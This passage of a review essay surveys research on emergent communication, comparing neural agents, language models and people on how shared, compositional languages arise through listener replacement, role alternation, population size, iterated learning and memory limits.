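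Communication has not been enough to produce every pattern. People tend to keep related words close together. For example, "checked" and "out" are closer in "I checked it out" than in "I checked the place you recommended out". In the path-description chains of 2019, sentences that split a phrase became rarer over the generations, which looked like the same preference. But Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, object that those agents received each path as a sequence and may have preferred sentences that followed its order.

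Zhang and colleagues tested the preference for keeping related words close in NeLLCom with unordered meanings. When the agents could talk about the full range of events, they settled on one dominant word order, whatever the distance between related words. When that range was halved, they put short phrases before long ones, which keeps related words close only in languages where the verb comes first. A consistent preference for closeness emerged only when the reward also depended on the listener interpreting each sentence word by word.

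## Populations of agents and replaced listeners

The agents in NeLLCom-X developed a trade-off between word order and case marking without new agents joining their groups. Groups of four people had also built compositional vocabularies without newcomers. Agents may therefore not need a chain of generations to develop such structure if they have to make themselves understood to changing partners. Researchers have tested this by giving a permanent speaker one new listener after another, and by letting a population talk in changing pairs.

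### One speaker, fifty listeners

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, trained one speaker for 300,000 steps and gave it a new listener with random weights every 6,000 steps, for a total of 50 listeners. For comparison, other speakers kept the same listener throughout. Replacing listeners is not iterated learning in the strict sense, because no speaker learns from the output of an earlier one. A new listener can change the language only through the speaker's reward.

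The game had 32 objects (eight colors and four shapes) and two-letter messages from an eight-letter alphabet, and the listener chose among five candidates. Both networks learned with REINFORCE, including the usual bonus for spreading probability over several messages. Li and Bowling repeated every experiment 1,000 times.

To measure how easy a language was to teach, they froze the speaker, made it always send its most probable message, and trained 30 new listeners on that language for 1,000 steps. They counted a language as easier to teach if the listeners' success rose faster. In tests on ready-made languages, listeners learned a perfectly compositional language much faster than shuffled versions of it. Kharitonov and Baroni showed that this advantage depends on the task, and the task used here suits a compositional code.

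Speakers in both conditions eventually won about 97 percent of rounds. With new listeners, the languages became easier to teach as training went on, and topographic similarity rose to 0.59. With a permanent listener, the languages became harder to teach, and similarity fell to 0.51. The drawings in Fay and Ellison's experiment had likewise become harder for outsiders to understand.

A difference of 0.08 is modest. The best languages from the runs with new listeners were almost perfectly regular, but the average language was not. Ren and colleagues had also found that replacing only the listener did not help their networks with unseen objects, while replacing both the speaker and the listener did.

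Li and Bowling then gave the speaker several listeners at once and rewarded it with their average success. Each listener still lasted 6,000 steps, so in a group of ten a new one arrived every 600 steps. Mixing experienced and inexperienced listeners weakened the effect, although Li and Bowling had thought it might do the opposite. The table gives the share of rounds won just after a new listener arrived, and the final topographic similarity when the researchers replaced the listeners one at a time or all together.

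| Listeners | Rounds won after one replacement | Similarity, one at a time | Similarity, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

When a speaker's only listener is new, success falls to 20 percent, the chance level with five candidates. The speaker earns little reward, so the bonus for spreading probability across messages dominates its training. Its messages become more varied, and it can settle on ones that the new listener learns more quickly. When one listener in a group of ten is replaced, the other nine still understand the old messages, so the speaker has little to gain from changing them.

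The measurements fit this explanation. The entropy of the speaker's messages jumped whenever a new listener joined a group of one or two, but not in a group of ten. When Li and Bowling halved the weight of the bonus, new listeners no longer had a visible effect. Changing partners therefore helped only when the change was abrupt and the speaker was still exploring.

### Replacing part of a population

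Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, replaced speakers as well as listeners. In their game, one agent had to find out two attributes of an object, such as its color and shape, and the other saw the object and answered in single symbols. The population had five agents of each kind, and at regular intervals the researchers replaced one agent of each kind with an untrained network. There was no separate copying phase, so newcomers learned the language by playing with agents that already knew it.

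The test used combinations of attribute values, such as green and dotted, that had never occurred together in training. Both answers had to be right, which happens by chance once in 16 attempts. Replacement raised accuracy from 13 percent to 46 percent in the best configuration. The choice of which agents to replace, whether random ones, the oldest or mostly the weakest, made little difference. Populations without replacement usually did somewhat better than single pairs, but the difference was often not significant.

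In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) used 16 speakers and 16 listeners and replaced a quarter of them every 5,000 steps. Untrained listeners learned the resulting languages faster than the language of an isolated pair only when the researchers had replaced the worst agents. The ranking of agents took into account how quickly each had learned, so it may have favored speakers whose messages were easy to learn. The evidence is thin, though, because all ten runs of the learning test used the same frozen speaker.

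The agents did best when Dagan and colleagues also let the design of the networks evolve, replacing the worst agents with slightly altered versions of the best. The learners and the language then adapted to each other.

### Why a new listener helps

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explained the benefit of new listeners by splitting the training objective in two. In their game, the listener reconstructs the whole object, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one. On average, this loss equals

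H(X | M) + E[D(ρ* ‖ ρ)],

where X is the object, M is the message, ρ is the listener's probabilities after a message, and ρ* is the probabilities of the best possible listener for the speaker's current language. The first term is the uncertainty that even the best listener would have, because the language is ambiguous. The second, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual listener falls short of the best one.

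In the world of four objects, the best listener for the color-only language gives a box and a circle equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. If the actual listener always gives the box a probability of 90 percent, the second term adds 0.74 bits.

The first term of the loss is zero for all 24 unambiguous languages, compositional or holistic. Only the co-adaptation loss can favor a compositional language, and only while the listener is still learning. Once a listener has memorized every message, its co-adaptation loss is close to zero for any language, so the pressure for structure disappears. A new listener raises the loss again, and it then falls fastest for languages that are easy to learn.

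A permanent listener also overfits. Rita and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects. The speaker's messages soon became unambiguous, even for objects it had not seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the two networks had learned to use the messages in the same way only for the training objects.

The researchers compared a permanent listener with one that they restarted after every speaker update and then trained for a limited time.

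| Listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Permanent, best of the standard remedies for overfitting | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Restarted, stopped when it began to overfit | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Restarted, best fixed training time | 0.95 | 0.42 |

With fewer than 50 training steps, the restarted listener learned too little, and with more than 250 it overfitted like the permanent one. Ren and colleagues had found a similar optimum for the training time of new speakers. Restarting the listener this often takes a lot of computation, and it is one of several ways to control overfitting. The second row shows that a permanent listener can provide much of the benefit if something else keeps it from memorizing.

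Accuracy and topographic similarity rose and fell together as training time varied. Runs with a permanent listener all stayed within a narrow range of both measures, which may be why Chaabouni and colleagues found no link between structure and generalization. On photographs, restarting the listener also improved accuracy, but the gains did not come with higher topographic similarity.

### Agents that speak and listen

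In all these experiments, an agent either speaks or listens for its whole life. A speaker never hears another speaker, so it can't copy one. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues removed this restriction in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026). Any two members of their population can meet, and either can be the speaker.

Both agents see the same scene, for example three patches of color, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to single out the target. An agent has one network for objects and one for symbols, and it uses both networks in both roles. They give a similarity s(i, w) between each object i and each symbol w. The speaker prefers symbols with a high score

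s(t, w) − log Σ exp s(i, w),

where t is the target and the sum runs over the other objects. A symbol with a similarity of 2 to the target and 1 and 0.5 to the other two scores 0.53. A symbol with a similarity of 3 to the target but also 3 to one of the others scores −0.08, because it would not tell them apart. The listener simply picks the object most similar to the symbol it received.

Each agent changes only its own weights, and no error signal passes from one network to the other. The speaker learns only from its successes, through REINFORCE. The listener is told the right answer and reduces

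−log p(target | symbol) − 0.2 · log p(symbol | scene, target).

The listener's training has two parts. The first trains it to understand the symbol, and the second, an imitation loss, trains it to choose the same symbol when it describes that target itself. Agents update after every interaction instead of averaging over a batch, and their next interaction is usually with a different partner. In a test with 100 agents, batches of 10 to 500 interactions led to less success and less agreement than updating after every interaction.

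Toquebiau and colleagues measured agreement as conventionality, the probability that two agents in a population use the same symbol for the same thing in the same scene. If u agents out of N use a particular symbol, it is

Σ u(u − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

summed over the symbols. If eight of ten agents use one symbol and two use another, conventionality is (56 + 2)/90, or 64 percent. A single dissenter among ten already lowers it to 80 percent.

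The table shows results for populations of ten agents after two million interactions on the color task, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the number of symbols that make up 95 percent of what the agents say.

| Agents | Rounds won | Conventionality | Symbols in regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 99.1% | 93.2% | 8.8 |
| Both roles, no imitation | 99.5% | 76.5% | 20.5 |
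| Fixed roles, no imitation | 97.4% | 5.8% | 30.4 |

### Success without a shared language

The agents with fixed roles won almost as many rounds as the others, even though their speakers agreed only 5.8 percent of the time (see table). That is not much more than the 3.3 percent expected if two speakers chose at random among 30 equally common symbols. Each speaker had its own code, and the listeners had learned all of them.

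This works because the game penalizes only some disagreements between speakers. If one speaker uses symbol 17 for red and another uses 42, a listener can learn both without any loss. Symbol 17 becomes ambiguous only if a speaker also uses it for blue, because the listener can't tell who is speaking. With plenty of symbols, speakers can avoid such clashes without agreeing on anything. On a task with photographs of celebrities' faces, the conventionality of speakers with fixed roles was 81 percent when only ten symbols were available, 18 percent with 100 and 6 percent with 500. Agents with both roles kept using 31 to 35 symbols, no matter how many more were available.

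When agents alternate roles, what they learn as listeners affects how they speak, because they use the same weights for both. An agent that learns to understand the symbol 17 as red also becomes more likely to say 17 for red. Each agent therefore learns to speak partly from the output of others who learned in the same way, which is a form of iterated learning without generations.

The comparison on the color task is not quite fair, because the agents with fixed roles had no imitation loss. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore gave them one on the faces task, but their conventionality rose only from 14 to 19 percent, compared with 68 percent for agents that had both roles and no imitation loss. A stronger imitation loss raised their conventionality to 34 percent but lowered their success from 89 to 77 percent. Alternating roles thus accounts for most of the agreement, and imitation adds to it.

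Fixed roles do not always lead to private codes, however. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found that speakers who shared listeners used similar messages, even though the messages could be up to ten symbols long. They suggest that a common listener is enough for a common language if the speakers learn fast compared with the listener. The two experiments differ in their games, networks and training, so it is unclear which difference matters. Either way, a high success rate is no evidence that a population has one language, so researchers have to compare the speakers directly.

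Small groups can reach agreement too. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents that could all communicate with one another had an alignment score of 0.70 after 100 episodes and 0.98 after 10,000. The population also recovered after a new agent joined.

### What a newcomer has to learn

A shared language should be easier to learn, since a newcomer does not have to learn a separate code for each speaker. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this by training populations of 100 agents on the color task, with different weights on the imitation loss, until they won 95 percent of rounds. They then added one untrained agent that only listened, and counted the interactions it needed to reach the same success rate. When the original population had trained without imitation, the new agent needed about 10,000 interactions on average. With the strongest imitation, which had produced the most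 conventional languages, it needed fewer than 5,000.

The more conventional languages gave the newcomers more consistent examples, but they also used fewer symbols, so there was less to learn. The experiment does not separate these two advantages. Li and Bowling instead tested how easy a single speaker's language was to teach, and there the advantage came from regular messages.

The model also scaled to much larger populations. On photographs of everyday scenes, with 100,000 interactions per agent on average, the results were:

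| Agents | Rounds won | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Each pair met about 11,000 times in the population of ten but only about 100 times in the population of 1,000. The agents still reached the same level of agreement, so they do not need a long history with a particular partner. Success was slightly lower in the larger populations, where a useful symbol takes longer to spread.

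These agents send only one symbol at a time, so their languages cannot be compositional. Each symbol for a face stands for a combination of features, such as smiling, young and blond. The vocabulary is fixed at 100 symbols, so agents cannot invent a new one when the existing ones fail. No agent ever leaves the population, and the newcomer was added as a test, not as part of a continuing turnover. The experiment therefore shows that changing partners can produce a shared vocabulary without generations, but it does not test whether the same is true of a shared grammar.

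### Group size in people and networks

For people, the number of partners does seem to affect grammar. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (2019), Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari divided about 150 people into groups of different sizes, which invented languages by playing a communication game. The larger groups created simpler and more consistent languages. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*, the small groups differed a lot from one another: some were very successful, and some never developed a systematic grammar.

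The evidence from existing languages is less clear. *Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary* describes the common observation that the languages of small, isolated communities often have many irregularities, while languages with many speakers, such as English and Mandarin, tend to have simpler structure. One possible cause is that learners in a large community hear more varied speech, but *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* (2015) rejects that explanation. *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages* (Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) disputes the closely related claim that people who often talk to strangers have simpler languages. The effect of group size is harder to isolate in real communities than in a laboratory because they also differ in their history and their contact with other languages.

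Most early experiments with networks found little or no benefit from larger populations. Rita and colleagues confirmed this with populations of identically designed agents, in which speakers and listeners met at random. As the populations grew, the languages became neither more compositional nor more consistent, and accuracy on unseen objects declined slightly.

They then gave each agent its own learning speed by varying how often it updated its weights after a game. In these mixed populations, increasing the number of speakers from 2 to 20, with an equal number of listeners, raised topographic similarity by 22 percent on average. The speakers' messages also became almost identical, and the results varied much less from run to run.

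Experiments that gave all speakers one learning speed and all listeners another suggest why. Fast speakers with slow listeners developed more structured languages, and slow speakers with fast listeners developed less structured ones. A fast listener adapts to almost any unambiguous code, so its co-adaptation loss stays close to zero and puts no pressure on the speaker. A slow listener keeps the speaker under pressure, much as a new one does. A larger population with mixed learning speeds is more likely to include some very slow listeners.

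Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, list making agents differ from one another and having them alternate between speaking and listening among the ways to make networks benefit from group size as people do. In NeLLCom-X, agents had both roles, and their trade-off grew stronger with group size. In the color game of Zhang and colleagues, having several listeners made the categories more convex, although the speakers had a fixed role.

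In Rita and colleagues' experiments, even the largest mixed populations did not surpass the best small one, which had two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen learning speeds. But a large population came close to this result without anyone having to choose the speeds. The researchers caution that it is unclear what a network's learning speed corresponds to in people.

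## People, neural networks and language models on the same tasks

Networks and people often seem to differ, for example in the effect of group size. These differences are hard to interpret when the tasks, objects and measures also differed. Researchers have therefore begun to run the same experiments on people, small networks and large language models. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) partly motivated this work by listing the human patterns that networks had failed to reproduce.

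### Mismatches between people and networks

Galke and colleagues began with three findings about people: they learn compositional languages more easily, they use these languages to name new things in ways that strangers understand, and larger groups create more compositional languages. Networks had clearly reproduced only the first. Chaabouni and colleagues had found network codes that generalized without being compositional, and larger populations of networks did not develop more structure unless the agents differed in learning speed.

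They suggested this was because networks lacked two human constraints. People cannot remember a separate way of speaking for every partner, so a larger group has to settle on something regular, whereas a network usually has enough weights to memorize each partner's code. People also take turns speaking and listening. Of the 13 papers on networks that Galke and colleagues compared, only one had agents that did both.

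Later experiments support the idea about taking turns at speaking and listening. Galke and Raviv report that when Michel and colleagues tied each speaker to a listener in 2023, so that the two formed a single agent, larger populations developed more compositional languages. Alternating roles also accounted for most of the agreement among the agents that Toquebiau and colleagues studied, although those agents' messages could not be compositional because each was a single symbol.

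The idea about memory is harder to test. Galke and colleagues proposed giving networks too few weights to memorize every partner's messages. But networks train well partly because they have many more weights than a task requires, and Galke and Raviv concluded that cutting the number to the theoretical minimum is not feasible.

Their review also describes a mismatch between networks and humans in word length. Frequent words tend to be short in human languages, which linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. Networks did not show this pattern at first, because speakers had no penalty for long messages, which are easier for the listener to tell apart. The pattern appeared only after researchers penalized long messages and trained the listener to guess as early as possible.

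Galke and Raviv argue that the apparent mismatch in generalization between people and neural networks probably came from a poor measure of structure. Teaching both the same languages is a direct way to check this.

### Ten languages, three kinds of learners

In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) used ten languages that groups of people had invented in Raviv and colleagues' experiment on community size. Each language has words for 23 scenes, in which one of four shapes moves in some direction. The topographic similarity of the languages ranges from 0.09 to 0.85. In an unstructured language, the words for the same shape moving in two different directions might be "kuim" and "goom", and in a structured one "fest-ii" and "fest-ui".

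There were three kinds of learners:

- 100 people, ten per language, whose data came from an earlier study
- 1,000 small LSTM networks with random starting weights, 100 per language
- GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI.

The networks followed the same steps as the people, over 100 rounds. In each round they saw the scenes with their words, picked the scene that matched a word, and produced words. GPT-3.5 learned from its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt listed the 23 scenes with their words, followed by one scene without a word, and the model supplied the missing word. Learners then named the familiar scenes as a test of memory, and 13 new scenes as a test of generalization.

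Galke and colleagues measured the similarity of two words as 1 minus the distance that Kirby and colleagues had used for transmission error. "Muif-a" and "muif-i" score 0.83, while "kokoke" and "seefe" score 0.17. New scenes have no correct word, so the researchers scored generalization by pairing every new scene with every familiar one and correlating the distance between the scenes with the distance between the learner's words for them. A learner who has learned "muif" for a shape and keeps using it when that shape moves in a new direction gets a high score.

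The distance between two scenes is the difference between their directions in degrees divided by 180, plus 1 if their shapes differ. Taken literally, this formula puts directions of 45 and 315 degrees 1.5 apart, although the angle between them is only 90 degrees. That adds some noise to the scores, but for all three kinds of learners.

More structure in the language led people, neural networks and language models to name new scenes more systematically. It also brought the machines' names closer to the human ones.

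| Structure of the language | Person | Network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
| Low | woti | kite | hihi |
| Middle | powi | powu-u-u | powee |
| Fairly high | muif-i | muif-a | muif-i |
| High | wef-ks | wef-kks | wef-kks |

Like the machines in the first rows, people who learned the same unstructured language disagreed on names for new scenes, because the language has no pattern to extend and any new word is a guess.

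In the memory test, people got 33.3 percent of the familiar words wrong, the networks 13.9 percent and GPT-3.5 7.4 percent. The mistakes followed a similar trend, with the wrong words closer to the right ones in more structured languages for all three. The trend was weaker for the networks than for people, probably because long training had made memorizing easier for the networks. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is thin, because 7.4 percent of 230 words is only 17 mistakes. The model also had every correct word in its prompt and only needed to copy it.

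By round 60, the networks had learned every language well, with an average similarity to the correct words of at least 0.8. As training continued, the advantage of structured languages shrank in the memory test but grew in naming new scenes. This fits the earlier contrast in iterated learning between stopping training early, which works only for a limited time, and withholding examples.

Early in training, the networks often did best with moderately structured languages. One such language marks diagonal movement but does not distinguish between the diagonals, so a learner has fewer words to remember. This early advantage resembles the one that ambiguous languages have in chains without communication.

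Galke and colleagues also reanalyzed data on how well language models inflect unfamiliar words in real languages. The models were less accurate in languages with more irregular forms (rank correlation −0.96). They note that small communities tend to have less regular languages and little text to train on.

The experiment shows that networks with no previous language, like people, learn a language better when it is more structured. But groups of people invented all ten languages, so the languages may suit human learners in ways that the structure score doesn't measure. People watched videos, while the networks received shape and direction as separate numbers, so the networks already had the two categories a compositional word needs. The networks also learned from correct answers rather than by playing a game for reward, so the study doesn't explain how structure would arise in a game.

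### What a pretrained model already knows

The small networks and GPT-3.5 gave similar results, but these are different kinds of evidence because the networks began with random weights, while GPT-3.5 had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Its preference for structured languages could come from that text. Galke and Raviv write that training on human data can explain most of the similarities researchers have found between people and large language models.

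If chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior, chains of pretrained models may converge to patterns the models learned from human language. A compositional language at the end of such a chain would therefore be weak evidence about how compositional languages first arose. Adult participants pose the same problem because they already speak a language, which is why Galke and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 to them.

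Training the same kind of network on different data can help show where a model's preference comes from. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained small language models on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order. The models did better when modifiers such as adjectives and relative clauses came before the noun. This order matches neither the most common patterns in human languages nor people's preferences in learning experiments.

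By contrast, models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text per real language did best on languages with subject-verb-object order, such as English, and worst on those with subject-object-verb order, the most common in the world. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the languages with the most and best text mostly have the English order. They also caution that the artificial sentences had no meaning, which may have influenced the preferences found with them.

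Another way is to remove the direct evidence for a pattern from the training text. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs", and people who learn an invented language tend to keep the adjective closer to the noun even when they have never been shown a number and an adjective together. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and rewrote every noun phrase they found with more than one such modifier so that each noun had only one.

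Models of three sizes, trained from scratch on this text, still preferred the normal order in 70 to 76 percent of 150 test pairs, where chance is 50 percent. People show the strongest preference when they combine a word like "this" with an adjective, but the models showed their weakest preference for that combination. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld could not explain the models' preference by how strongly each kind of word is associated with nouns. Their method removes direct examples of a pattern, but the models were still trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary English, so it only reduces the problem of prior exposure.

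### Language models as speaker and listener

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, adapted the 2015 experiment with human pairs to Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta. The model had to name 27 combinations of three shapes, three colors and three amounts (one, two or three copies), which the prompt described in text. The starting words were made of random syllables, such as "watopo", and the model learned words for 15 of the 27 combinations.

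Each copy of the model kept its vocabulary as a list in its prompt, and when it produced a new word for an item, that word replaced the old one. Two copies played a referential game for four rounds of 30 turns, alternating as speaker and listener. A random guess had a 25 percent chance of being right. The list also recorded whether the last exchange about each item had succeeded, which was meant to encourage distinct words. Afterwards, each copy named all 27 combinations.

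In 15 simulations, the copies chose the right word for an item 97 percent of the time but reproduced it exactly only 45 percent of the time, even though the answer was in the prompt. They won about 70 percent of exchanges in the first round of the game and about 75 percent later, not a significant improvement. But the words became more systematic, and the more systematic vocabularies extended better to new items (correlation of 0.74).

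In the most systematic vocabulary, "su" meant one copy, "pepi" two and "pitite" three, and "ginu" usually stood for the second shape. "Ginupepi" meant two copies of that shape in any of the three colors. The first human chains had also lost their color distinctions, which Kirby and colleagues connected to people's attention to shape. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model lost them instead because language models make better use of information at the start and end of a prompt, and color stood between shape and amount in each entry.

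The game did little to prevent this loss. A language that doesn't distinguish colors has only nine words for the 27 combinations. If the listener sees the target and three other combinations chosen at random, a pair using this language still wins about 89 percent of the time, because the other combinations usually differ from the target in shape or amount.

The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations, in which each new pair learned part of the previous pair's vocabulary. After one generation, the models reproduced the words much more accurately, as people do in such chains. But the number of distinct words for the 27 combinations fell from about 19 (71 percent) to about 14 (52 percent). The words also grew longer, and the pairs did not communicate any better.

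Topographic similarity rose slightly over the generations, but not significantly, even though the researchers always passed on the vocabulary of whichever agent scored higher on that measure. That selection should have pushed the chains toward structure. The loss of distinct words was only just significant (p = 0.046), with only six chains.

Capone computed the same share for the 2008 human chains, which also had 27 meanings. After ten generations, the languages had 0.14 distinct words per meaning when people only learned and passed them on, and 0.59 when the experimenters filtered out ambiguous words. The models' 0.52 is much closer to the filtered human chains. But the models also communicated, and human pairs who both learned and communicated in a 2015 experiment developed compositional languages.

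Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer several explanations. The whole vocabulary fits easily in the prompt, so the model does not need short or regular words to save memory. They also had the model always choose the most probable continuation. If it repeats a word by mistake, the duplicate in the vocabulary list makes further repetition more likely. Training may also explain the long words, since Galke and Raviv note that people who rate model answers tend to prefer longer ones.

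### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

The 2024 experiment had no human participants of its own, so Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues ran the same game with 45 people in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025). Thirty of them played in pairs, and the other 15 each played with Llama 3 70B. The researchers told everyone that their partner was a person, and reused the 15 earlier simulations as the data for pairs of models.

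| | Two people | Two models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word chosen after learning | 47% | 97% | – |
| Word reproduced exactly after learning | 10% | 45% | – |
| Exchanges won at the end | 80% | about 75% | 66% |
| Distinct words for the 27 items | 84% | 62% | closer to people |

The models did better in the first two rows largely because the answers were in their prompt. People had to remember the words and soon replaced most of them with their own. They won only 52 percent of exchanges in the first round but improved steadily, while the models started well and stayed at about the same level.

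The models' words were longer than people's and reused the same parts more often. One part could stand for several things, so the listener had to consider the other candidates to work out the meaning. People used more distinct words, varied the order of parts more, and sometimes had several forms for the same attribute. Some people showed the number of copies by repeating a word, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. This works for two or three copies but quickly becomes impractical for more.

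When a person played with a model, the vocabulary was more like that of two people in length, variety and word order. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model is the more flexible partner and adapts to strong human preferences. A simpler explanation may be that a person cannot easily remember long words with several meanings, whereas a model can use almost any word on its list, so the person's limits probably decide which words survive. Mixed pairs succeeded in fewer exchanges than the other pairs, and their languages had lower topographic similarity than those of the models alone. Nine of the 15 people believed that they had been talking to a person, but this belief made no significant difference to their success.

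In all three kinds of pairs, those with more structured languages communicated more successfully. This does not show that the model discovered structure by itself, because the prompt described every item with English words for its attributes. The model only had to match parts of words to categories it already had. The results are also specific to one model and one prompt format, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw similar but less successful communication with smaller models. The experiment had no generations, and nobody has yet compared chains of people and chains of models on this task.

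### Ten generations on a model's own text

The model's weights never changed in these games, but *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports chains in which they change with each generation. Language models trained on text that earlier models wrote produce less varied and lower-quality text, a decline called model collapse. The paper treats this as a case of iterated learning and uses it to test whether learning and communication are both necessary to keep a language compositional.

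Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation. As in neural iterated learning, only the text passed from one generation to the next, but each new learner was a pretrained model instead of a network with random weights. They did this for ten generations with two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and ran each condition five times.

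The researchers measured structure with a version of topographic similarity, the correlation across pairs of sentences between how much they differ in who did what to whom and how much they differ in grammatical form. For example, "Anna lent a bike to Tom" and "The bank lent some money to the farmer" have the same roles and form, which counts toward a high score. Ordinary human text scores 0.43. The researchers also used COGS, a test of whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and sentence types.

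In one condition, the next generation learned from all the passages. In another, it learned only from the 70 percent that a larger model scored highest. The scores reflected whether a passage was consistent, whether a reader could answer questions from it, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2.

| Measure | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
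|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, all passages | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Structure, best 70% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| COGS, all passages | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| COGS, best 70% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Without selection, structure rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting level. Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages made no difference, with a final score of 0.33, so the choice of passages mattered rather than the smaller amount of text. When the researchers narrowed the bottleneck to 5,000 passages, structure peaked earlier, after one or two generations.

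The early rise might mean that the models were cleaning up irregular human text. To test this, the researchers started other chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Structure began at 0.52, rose to 0.54 in the third generation and fell to 0.33 in the tenth. The researchers took this rise as evidence against the cleaning-up explanation, but a rise of 0.02 is small. It is more informative that the two sets of chains ended at similar levels, since Bayesian chains also lose the influence of their starting language.

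Other parts of the language changed in ways that resemble human learning. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 0.62 to 0.87. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" became "wringed" within three generations, while the common "went" largely survived all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence types kept 32 percent of its diversity, and the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Rhetorical questions and other forms that depend on context disappeared earlier than simple statements. The relation between frequency and loss closely matched a curve from published research on people (R² = 0.94).

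Selection for usefulness affected structure much as communication did in the experiments with human pairs, but it only roughly approximates a listener. The scoring model never replied or misunderstood anything, as the researchers acknowledge. It was also trained on human text, so its scores may have favored human-like sentences and reintroduced human structure in every generation. A scoring model from a different family gave the same result, but it too was trained on human text.

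The chains therefore show how a language that models learned from people deteriorates, and what slows this, but not how its structure arose. The paper tested compositional structure only in English. It compares the models with earlier human data rather than running a parallel experiment with people, and its bottleneck of 50,000 passages is about a thousand times wider than those in typical human chains.

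### What a model can remember

Galke and colleagues proposed that limited memory pushes people toward compositional languages. This is easier to test with a language model than with a small network, because an experimenter can control what the prompt contains. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, invented a code over 200 rounds. The eight objects were each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. The speaker sent two or three symbols, and the listener chose among four objects.

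Every copy saw the last 20 rounds. In one condition, the copies had nothing else. In three others, they also had a private notebook of up to 150 words that they rewrote each round, a list of ten entries that they edited one at a time, or this list plus a general note. In a fifth condition, the program kept a shared table of successful messages that both copies could read. The results table shows averages for the last 50 rounds over three runs with 27 possible messages.

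| Memory besides the last 20 rounds | Rounds won | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table | 83% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 66% | 0.35 |
| Notebook | 65% | 0.00 |
| List of entries | 53% | 0.18 |
| List and general note | 46% | 0.12 |

More memory did not always help. The lists filled up with outdated entries that contradicted one another, and the general notes only repeated the instructions in the prompt.

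The notebook became useful when there were more possible messages. With 25 two-symbol messages, copies with a notebook won 87 percent of rounds and copies without one won 75 percent. With 64 messages, they won 76 and 58 percent. Showing copies more past rounds did not close the gap. In single runs with 64 messages, copies without a notebook won 52 percent of rounds whether they saw the last 20 or the last 40, while copies that had a notebook and saw only ten past rounds won 94 percent.

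Missing information can't explain this, because the speaker could almost always look up an earlier message for the object. If each object is equally likely to be the target, the probability that it has appeared at least once in the last 20 rounds is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93 percent. The speaker had not settled on which message to keep, and the notebook gave it a place to record that decision. Even so, speakers with notebooks sometimes gave an old message a new meaning late in the game, which confused the listener.

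With exactly eight messages for eight objects, both kinds of copies won only 54 percent of rounds on average over eight runs. A perfect code must use every message, so once two objects share one, the pair can repair the code only by finding the one unused message. Runs either went fairly well or got stuck early.

The structure scores give the memory hypothesis some support. Copies with only the last 20 rounds in memory had the most systematic codes, but these codes were also more ambiguous. Three quarters of the objects shared a message with another object, so the listener relied on having only four candidates to choose from. Copies with notebooks mostly had a separate, unsystematic message for each object. But the scores varied widely between runs, and with 64 messages they were about the same without a notebook (0.25) as with one (0.26).

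Talebirad and colleagues tested one model, usually with a single run per setting, and no people. They acknowledge that the model came with ready-made categories, because the prompt listed objects under names such as "red_circle_small". One speaker's notebook began "A=red, B=small, C=blue", which is a compositional code written in English. The prompt also included an instruction to use distinct codes for different objects, so the pressure for expressivity came partly from that instruction. Many speakers still used the same message for more than one object.
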